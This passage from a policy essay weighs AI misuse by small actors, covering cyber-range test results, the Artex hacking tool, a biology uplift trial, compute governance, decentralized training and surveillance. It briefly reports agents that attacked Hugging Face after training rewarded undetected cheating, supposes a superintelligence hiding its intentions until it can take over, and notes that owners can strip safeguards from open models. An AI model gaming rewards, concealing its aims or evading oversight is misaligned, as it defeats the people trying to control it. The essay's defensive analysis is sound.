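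Another difficulty is time, which Buterin discussed with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI becomes superintelligent within a few years and, in one of the two endings, kills everyone. Buterin wrote a reply, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted and discussed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a reader's later version of the scenario, summarises part of the exchange. Buterin expected events to take longer than in *AI 2027* and thought people might be better at coordinating and defending themselves than it suggests. Kokotajlo agreed that if events took longer, people could produce more defensive technology.

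Buterin's complaint is a fair test of any AI catastrophe scenario. If the most advanced AI can invent a new disease in a week, other AIs a few months behind it should be able to do much useful work on detectors, filters and treatments. A scenario will naturally end badly if it gives attackers the technology of 2030 and defenders only that of 2025.

Defenders also need time to deploy a defence after inventing it. Suppose that small actors get a dangerous capability six months after the first developer does. Six months is enough time to fix a web browser and update it for most users, but not to replace the ventilation in every school and railway station, even if an AI designed the perfect filter on the first day. Defensive acceleration therefore helps most if people start before the dangerous capability exists, using whatever AI they have.

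Seth Herd, in a comment on Barten and Martin's post, thought that the defences they list would work against AGI but not really against superintelligence, which could innovate and strategise at a superhuman level. He called them a possibly crucial stopgap that would provide "months to years of improved safety". His pessimism is most persuasive if attackers have a superintelligence and defenders don't. If the defenders' superintelligence is at least as good as the attackers', it isn't obvious why defence should stop working.

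### When computing power stops measuring strength

The reply that defenders will have more computing power assumes that more computing power means more intelligence. Zuckerberg himself gives a reason to doubt this. In Meta's essay he writes that a self-improving AI could theoretically find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of electricity. If it has a share f of the world's computing power and gets m times as much intelligence from it as everyone else gets from theirs, it outweighs all of them together when

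f × m > 1 − f

With m = 100, a 1% share of the world's computing power is just enough. A large laboratory could have that much, but a small actor almost certainly wouldn't. Someone with a millionth of it would need to use that share about a million times more efficiently than everyone else. So recursive self-improvement first threatens the balance between states and large firms, which is assumed to be fairly stable in the argument about small actors. A small actor would benefit if the crucial discoveries took very few chips to make, or if it stole them from a laboratory that then used them less well. Neither seems likely, but nobody has seen an AI improve itself this far.

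In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin explained that how much a lead matters also depends on how AI improves. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, an AI that starts twice as strong as its rival remains twice as strong. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, where whoever makes the first big discovery uses it to find all the others before anyone else can.

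In the second case, a small lead can quickly become a large one. Suppose that an AI's speed of improvement is proportional to the square of its ability, so that doubling its ability makes it improve four times as fast, and that one AI starts 10% ahead of another. By the time the weaker AI is 10 times as capable as it was at the start, the stronger one is 100 times as capable as it was, and 11 times as capable as the weaker one. Two laboratories that seem evenly matched might therefore be far apart within a year.

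Zuckerberg proposes two ways to keep a balance despite this. Several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and if some of their superintelligences were benevolent, they could check one another. He doesn't rely much on this because he sees no clear reason to expect benevolence. He would prefer that Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies together build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting the "significant majority" of it to what individual people want.

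This confuses a majority of the computing power with a majority of the intelligence, although he says people must direct the intelligence. Suppose the companies give 20% of their computing power to self-improving AI and 80% to people's personal agents. If the self-improving AI is 100 times as efficient, people direct only about 4% of the intelligence.

The companies could fix this by giving every personal agent the same improvements, so that people direct 80% again. But then a murderer's agent also gets 100 times as much out of the same hardware. The police would keep their relative lead, but far more people might suddenly be able to carry out an attack that the police can't stop in time.

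Zuckerberg also writes that a laboratory which doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards self-improvement will "inherently fall behind". Every laboratory therefore has a reason to give its AI a little more computing power for this than its rivals do. He says that laboratories should watch these AIs' objectives carefully, and coordinate if one shows any sign of harmful behaviour. That is sensible advice for five or ten companies that know one another, but it would be useless for a million strangers. Zuckerberg is relying on a few large companies to hold most of the world's computing power and cooperate to control the danger he considers most fundamental.

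## What cyberattacks and biology show so far

If small actors get each dangerous capability some months after the first developer does, defenders have those months to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Computer security and biology are the two fields with some evidence so far about how long the buffer lasts and how people use it.

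Toner accepts much of the argument about small actors, including that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she doesn't accept that governments should therefore try to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading, because repeating a given result gets cheaper so quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so people should also work to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

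The basic sum is

exposed time = time defenders need − diffusion lag

If defenders need 9 months and the lag is 4 months, they are exposed for 5 months. The 9 is invented, but the 4 is close to some measured lags for open models. The length of exposure also varies by defender. With the same 4-month lag, a company that can patch its web browser in three weeks is never exposed, while a hospital that needs three years to replace its old computers is exposed for 32 months.

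Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and by forecasting them better so that defenders can start work before they exist. With three months' warning, the defenders in the example would be exposed for only two months. Much of the defensive work she suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, has little to do with AI. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

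Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and each takes nine months to prepare for, defenders will always be exposed to something, unless the same preparations work against several capabilities. Toner admits she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also mentions that there would be no buffer if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

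### Tests on simulated networks

AISI's simulated company network, the one with the 32-step attack, gives a rough measure of the buffer for one kind of cyberattack. No model had completed the attack before April 2026. That month AISI gave ten attempts to Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, and it succeeded in three. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Later results on the same network were:

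| Model | Weights | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no model had completed before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

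Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So the buffer for this attack was under four months, if one success in ten attempts counts as having the capability. For an attacker it may well count, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures and responds.

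By a stricter standard, Kimi K3 was further behind. In joint tests by CAISI and AISI, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker take control of the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

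All these attacks were on an easy target. The models started with access to the network, AISI had planted a route through it, and nobody was defending it. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself.

AISI then spent five months preparing a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had hoped the test would stay useful for several months.

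The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a median cost and time of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

There are several reasons to discount the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an alarm. A standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also misconfigured the network, so the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though still without a password. But AISI describes the result as a floor, because a human helper or better tools might have made the models more effective.

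Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he is worried because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

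Haigh expects open models to match the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. OpenAI released Astra to the public in mid-November, so an equivalent open model would arrive between mid-March and mid-May. A company that started work on the day of Astra's release and needed nine months would be exposed for three to five months. Many companies will start later and be exposed for longer.

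Faster progress makes the buffer harder to interpret. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber task models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with AISI's previous estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend. By this measure, someone 8 months behind the leader has half the leader's ability if ability doubles every 8 months, and so does someone 4.7 months behind if it doubles every 4.7 months. The lag can therefore shrink without attackers getting any closer to defenders in ability. But a hospital still loses more than three months of preparation, because it doesn't replace its computers any faster when AI improves faster.

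### What Anthropic did with its head start

Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, claiming it was too powerful, as the journalist Kumail Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Toner recommends almost exactly this approach, in which one company temporarily delays the spread of a capability and defenders use the delay.

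But Anthropic couldn't control how long the delay would last. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, passing 71.4% of expert-level tasks to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so the more important date for defenders was probably late July, when anyone would be able to download Kimi K3.

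So the defenders had about three and a half months. AISI wrote in May that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. That is encouraging evidence about finding flaws, but defenders still have to write each patch and get people to install it. A published patch also gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was, so a machine that nobody updates can be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

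Haigh's advice suggests that installation is the slow part. He wants organisations to:

- fix flaws within hours, not days;
- disconnect systems that don't need the internet;
- take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them;
- rehearse what they would do after a break-in.

He says none of this advice is new. Organisations that have ignored it for years may be slow to follow it now, no matter how good AI is at finding their flaws.

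### Artex

By November, attackers were using AI in this way against real organisations. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a free program that can turn almost any language model into a hacking tool. The FBI said people "with minimal technical expertise" can use it to run complex attacks on several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

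One campaign in the alert took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports. Another compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI most often found Chinese models on the systems attackers used, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed their popularity to their balance of ability and low cost and their lack of visible guardrails.

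This is good evidence that AI has lowered the skill needed for some break-ins, but it is less clear as evidence about small actors with their own models. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state. DeepSeek publishes model weights but also sells access to its models, so an attacker using one may not be running his own copy. Amazon found groups that stole other people's login keys for AI services and used them to pay for more attacks.

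Attackers preferred DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap but not the strongest open models available. Models seem to have been good enough for ordinary crime against badly defended targets for some time. If so, how far open models lag behind the frontier matters less for such crime than how many organisations haven't fixed well-known problems. The lag would matter more for an attack on a well-defended power grid, which is closer to what premise 4 is about.

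Artex also shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool. Its developer said he had no part in the attacks and took the program down in October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition are still circulating. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and the true number of installations is probably much higher.

### An experiment with 153 novices

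Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed partly because its members lacked practical laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI can make up for that lack. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling steps in building a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet.

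The main outcome was whether a participant completed the central sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a negligible difference.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

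The trial rules out a very large effect for these people and these models. If AI in mid-2025 had turned most novices into competent virologists, far more than four would have finished. The results also suggest that a model's score on written biology questions overstates how much the model helps someone in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues ran their study in the summer of 2025, so it provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Newer models may explain a failed step better and detect mistakes sooner. The participants also had limited time and no special reason to persist, while Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years.

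Developers' own published judgements are less reassuring. Early in 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had already begun. If open models are less than a year behind, that buffer is probably over by now. The trial suggests that OpenAI's warning came early. An early warning is better than a late one, but people may stop listening if developers say "on the cusp" for several years.

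In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both are the company's own assessments.

Anthropic's finding and the trial's result are compatible. A group that already has a laboratory and trained staff may lack only one piece of specialist knowledge, which is the easiest thing for a model to provide. A novice also lacks the laboratory, the training and nearly everything else. If this is right, AI will help organised groups like Aum first and lone amateurs later. Potential attackers would then be far fewer than people with a model, but they would be the more dangerous ones.

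### Will small disasters come first?

Scott Alexander is fairly relaxed about people misusing open models, because he expects small disasters to come first and make governments act. In Astral Codex Ten he argues that the public hates preparing for a threat but loves reacting to one, citing 9/11, COVID and the Hugging Face attack. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars in damage with open models, after which everyone will panic and ban them. He would rather let this happen than use up political influence now on a ban he thinks would fail.

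He applies the same reasoning to biology. Most people who attempt bioterrorism are very bad at it, and in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He says AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would kill two. Governments would then ban everything long before anyone could wipe out a town.

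The median death toll is a poor guide to the worst attack. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth kills a million people, the median is still zero. An AI that made the typical attack twice as effective might also produce no visible change, because twice zero is still zero. Even if an attack killed two people, investigators would still have to find out whether AI had helped, and how much.

Alexander considers the strongest counterargument to his own view to be that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short interval between AI doubling attackers' effectiveness and multiplying it by 1,000. The chance of this depends heavily on how long the interval lasts. Getting from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings. If each took 4.7 months, the doubling time for task lengths in AISI's cyber tests, the interval would last about three and a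 half years. With an average of one AI-assisted attempt a year, the chance of no attempt would be 3% over that interval, compared with 61% over six months.

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. The higher frequency helps his case a good deal, because at five attempts a year the chance of getting no warning in six months falls to 8%. He also thinks hacking will get people's attention even if no biological attack comes first.

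The calculation assumes that attacks get deadlier in small steps, which is doubtful. Alexander points out that classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale. A contagious disease does, because each victim can infect others. An attacker who moves from one of those agents to a contagious disease skips the doublings in between, so the first successful attack of that kind could be the disaster itself, with only failures before it.

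A careful attacker might also avoid giving any warning. Alexander exempts superintelligence that wants to take over from his theory, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. A patient person with an obedient AGI might do the same. If he wanted to kill as many people as possible, the AGI would presumably advise him against a small first attack. The warnings would have to come from less careful people, and Amodei's description of most individual attackers suggests there would be many of them.

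Events in late 2026 partly test Alexander's theory. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı* reports that some online services at the department, which pays benefits, were still down on the fifth day. The British government hadn't said who was responsible.

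Governments did react. The FBI launched a 90-day campaign, Countershift, to help organisations defend themselves against tools like Artex (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. These steps fit Alexander's view that attacks get attention, but a campaign, some advice and a promise to hold talks fall far short of the panic he predicts. The damage may not yet be large enough to cause panic. Two of his examples, 9/11 and COVID, were enormous disasters, so they don't show that small ones would.

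A ban after the first serious attack would also leave small actors with every model they had already downloaded. It would work well if causing much more damage required the next generation of models, but badly if attackers could improve the existing ones with better software, as Artex's users have done. Alexander's theory therefore holds only if the first disaster comes before any model in circulation can cause a much larger one.

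### The case for familiar remedies

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal makes a broader sceptical case. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising what they see as apocalyptic claims by environmentalists, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. They conclude from their experience with climate change and nuclear power that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful remedies tend to be more ordinary and more readily available than either the alarmed or their critics suppose.

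They are most sceptical about the risk of AI systems acting against their developers. Every prominent incident so far, they write, involved models in training or testing, under conditions that pushed them to their limits. They think OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because training had rewarded undetected cheating and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

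None of this answers premise 3, which assumes obedient AI. On misuse, the essay mostly agrees with people who worry about small actors. According to the essay, software needn't be autonomous "to do terrible damage", and criminals and non-state groups are among those who could use it. The essay also argues that the fear of extinction has drawn attention away from these more obvious dangers. Its example is a 2025 RAND study, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would still be bad enough to plan for.

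Evidence from computer security supports the claim about ordinary remedies up to a point. Haigh recommends only standard measures, and attackers using Artex do well against neglected systems. If organisations followed the advice, many of these attacks would fail whatever model the attacker used. But the safeguards on commercial models that the essay relies on offer less protection in open models, because anyone who has a copy can remove them. The Artex attacks were also real attacks rather than tests.

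Familiar measures such as protective equipment, disease monitoring and vaccines would also help against a biological attack, but a country would have to start on most of them years in advance.

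## Finding and stopping small developers

Many defences take years to build, so governments may want to slow the spread of dangerous models in the meantime. To do that, they have to find out who is building or running them. A small actor might train a large model, train a small one, modify a copy of someone else's, or run a copy at home. Some of these activities leave far more traces than others.

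### What there is to see

A large training run is very hard to hide. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A hundred thousand H100s, Nvidia chips common in data centres, draw roughly 140 megawatts including cooling and other equipment, about as much as 100,000 homes. The power company knows about a load that size, and satellites can photograph the building. Kembery adds that the amount of computing gives regulators a rough idea of a model's abilities before its training is finished. Few developers can afford such runs, so regulators can leave everyone else alone.

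These advantages fade as matching a given model takes less computing. If the computing needed falls tenfold a year, a result that took 100,000 chips will take 100 chips three years later. Those chips would draw about 140 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use.

When someone trains a small model on rented chips, the cloud company knows who paid, how many chips they used and for how long. It could also ask large customers for identification, as banks do. But the bill doesn't show whether the customer trained a language model or simulated the weather. If developers own their chips, there may be a record of the sale. Sales records are useful while the chips are specialised, but if gaming cards become good enough, the records will include millions of people who bought them to play games.

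Altering a model usually takes far less computing power than training one, so there is less for authorities to detect. If the developer posts the altered model on a public website, authorities can see it and ask the site to delete it, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. RAND says there are millions of models, agents and applications less advanced than the frontier, and that they are spreading faster than any government can track.

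A model running on a home computer gives outsiders almost no sign that it is there. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes a hobbyist's tests of Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Many compressed versions of such models run on computers with 32 gigabytes of memory or less, and one fits easily into 16 gigabytes, though with mixed results. The computer uses about as much electricity as it would running a game, and once the model is downloaded, it doesn't need the internet.

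The owner also escapes the checks that a company runs alongside its model. Anthropic, for example, uses a separate program to block answers about biological weapons. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from March 2026, observes that such a program can't protect an open model, because anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the program out.

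The authorities could therefore learn about this person mainly from what he does outside his conversations with the model, such as ordering materials or breaking into a network. This is a reason to watch the suppliers of dangerous materials, who are far fewer than the owners of computers. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, already screen their customers. Most cyberattacks involve no similar supplier that the authorities could watch.

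### Chips, weights and uranium

Against terrorists, whom MAIM isn't meant to deter, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation. Their version has three parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "compute security" to mean knowing where every high-end AI chip is. A seller would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, helped by tamper-evident cameras, and check that owners destroy the chips they report as obsolete. A chip can also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and could shut down if taken to the wrong country. It might also need regular permission from its maker to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

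"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes information security, meaning the protection of weights and research secrets, that aims only to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders. Stopping the most capable states could take years, and would drive away the Chinese citizens who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. The paper argues that a company that publishes a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival state that steals one, because publication gives it to terrorists too. It calls for an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model as good as an expert virologist.

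They use "AI security" to mean the safeguards built into a model and the service around it. Developers would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a real virologist could get help that a stranger couldn't. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable for disasters they failed to prevent. Most of this works only while a company runs the model, so it depends on keeping the weights secret.

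The comparison with uranium suits chips better than model weights. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and find out if 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But when an employee copies a model's weights, nothing is missing. The employee can also give copies to a thousand people and still keep one.

Inspectors can count chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used for a model and its scores on standard tests. But better algorithms will let the same chip train a more capable model, whereas a kilogram of uranium will make about as much of a bomb in 2030 as it does today. Even if inspectors find 99% of the chips, the 1% they miss will become a greater concern each year.

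### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for dealing with this problem comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their main fear is AI that nobody can control, but they expect a halt to help against misuse as well. The draft has these limits:

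- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of both.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

The ban is strict enough that it would have blocked DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025 that took about four times the permitted computing. The treaty would still let people use existing models, so anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it.

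Inspectors would also have to tell whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually report this automatically, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first.

The limits would have to tighten if research continued. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the size of cluster worth monitoring falls threefold too. Here is what that does to their limits, with a tenfold fall for comparison:

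| Years after the start | Training ban (threefold fall) | Cluster limit in H100s (threefold fall) | Cluster limit in H100s (tenfold fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |

After four years at the slower rate, the limit would fall to a fifth of an H100, roughly equivalent to a good gaming card, and inspectors would have reason to inspect home computers. Patel and Han measured much slower progress in small training runs, a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the limit would take six years to fall to a single H100. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

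They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. If nobody finds better algorithms, the chip limits can stay roughly where they are. They also worry about sudden jumps in progress. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also discover a way to build AI that needs far less computing than current methods, which would make the chip limits nearly useless.

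Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Under their proposal, governments would interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and developers of medium-sized models would have to use approved methods.

That plan has to start before AGI exists. An AGI could supply the missing skills to anyone who had a copy, so far more than tens of thousands of people would be worth interviewing. Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained a model that can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. So the treaty is a way to stop small actors from getting AGI, but it would help much less once they have it.

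The treaty also needs nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They admit that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build trust. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, and expect states to break a moratorium unless it has verification and a threat of force behind it. The MIRI draft includes both, and would let members disrupt a project that ignored sanctions, but this makes it harder to get governments to sign.

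### Training on scattered machines

The treaty's limit on clusters is based on the assumption that a large training run needs its chips close together. It normally does, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years if the computers communicated in the usual way. Newer methods let each computer work alone for a while, then send a compressed summary of what it has learned. This makes such training practical, though somewhat less efficient.

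Several groups have now done it:

- *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a model with 72 billion parameters, which volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join, and the model did about as well as some older models of similar size that companies had trained in data centres.
- *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards.
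- CrowdGPT, a project from late 2026, uses the spare capacity of people's gaming computers. According to HeadTopics' *世界初の無料・データセンター不要・100％オープンなAIを構築する「CrowdGPT」*, so many people joined that its server crashed.

Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is above the level at which the MIRI treaty would require approval. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the level of the treaty's ban. He concludes that distributed training leaves a gap in the treaty, which chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections could help to close.

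These models are still far from the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest ones had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B is in the same range. The scale of scattered training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the frontier. If both trends continued, scattered training would catch up in about five and a half years.

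Epoch AI doubts that the growth trends in decentralized training will continue, because somebody has to supply the computers. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins. At its peak it had enough computing power to train a model the size of GPT-4 in about 100 days. Bitcoin is a more generous comparison. A network of its size, with some $30 billion of equipment, would be enough to train a leading model even now. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training has room to grow by a factor of between 30 and 3,000 but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

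The engineering is also unfinished. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a review from October, finds that most existing systems deal with only one of the difficulties. Companies as well as volunteers are working on these problems. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's method for training a model across distant data centres, which needs less bandwidth and copes better with broken hardware. Google has commercial reasons to want that, so a treaty restricting such research would require large companies to give up something useful.

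A lone attacker gains little directly from training on volunteers' computers. He would need hundreds of people to lend him their computers for weeks, and a project that recruits in public is easy to find. He could benefit more indirectly, because volunteers could go on producing open models, though much weaker ones, if the companies that now publish them stopped. Epoch AI similarly argues that rules that only work on large data centres cannot control what volunteers can train without one.

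Volunteers who contribute to a model don't always end up with a copy they can keep. In *Agora*, each contributor holds only part of the model, and the aim is that nobody can ever assemble the whole. If that works, no single person can get a full copy and train away its refusals. It would also be hard for one government to shut the model down, because the parts could be in many countries.

### Watching people instead of chips

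If the computers become too ordinary to track, a government could monitor the people who own them. Bostrom considers this in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", where he defines preventive policing as the ability to stop any individual or small group, almost without fail, from doing something catastrophic. In his extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and alerts human officers if someone seems to be doing something forbidden.

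Bostrom thinks watching everyone may soon be affordable. If it cost $140 a year to watch one person, watching all 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He isn't recommending that anyone build such a system now, and what a government might do with it is at least as worrying as the cost.

Camera surveillance might also not work very well against someone running a model at home. Software monitoring the footage could recognise a man growing bacteria in his kitchen, but a man typing questions to an AI looks like anyone else working at a computer. The software would have to read his screen and infer his intentions.

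Even very accurate software would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 10 million people run capable models at home and ten of them are planning an attack. Software that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 100,000 false alarms and ten correct ones. The police would have to investigate about 10,000 people for each plotter. They might manage that, but most of those people would have done nothing more than ask a strange question.

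Seth Herd hopes for monitoring that preserves privacy, an idea he takes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. For example, an AI on each computer could watch what happens there and report only things on a short list, such as plans for a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a version for inspecting laboratories, which they call speculative. An AI would examine a rival laboratory's code on site and reveal only whether the laboratory had kept to the rules.

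Using software to inspect computers seems more feasible for fifty laboratories than for ten million homes. A laboratory that refuses inspection attracts attention, and its rivals can insist on seeing the equipment. Home users control their own computers and could remove the inspection program unless the hardware prevented it. People would also need some assurance that the list of things the program checks for was as short as the government claimed, and that nobody would lengthen it after the next election.

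Zuckerberg's private mode, by contrast, would prevent even Meta from looking in. People have good reasons to want this, since they will tell their personal agents about their illnesses and marriages. An inspector of Omohundro's kind that reported only plans for mass murder might preserve most of this privacy. But the mode would then not be fully private, and Zuckerberg would have to decide whether to accept that exception. Without it, the police could notice such a plan only when someone started to carry it out.

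### The case for resilience

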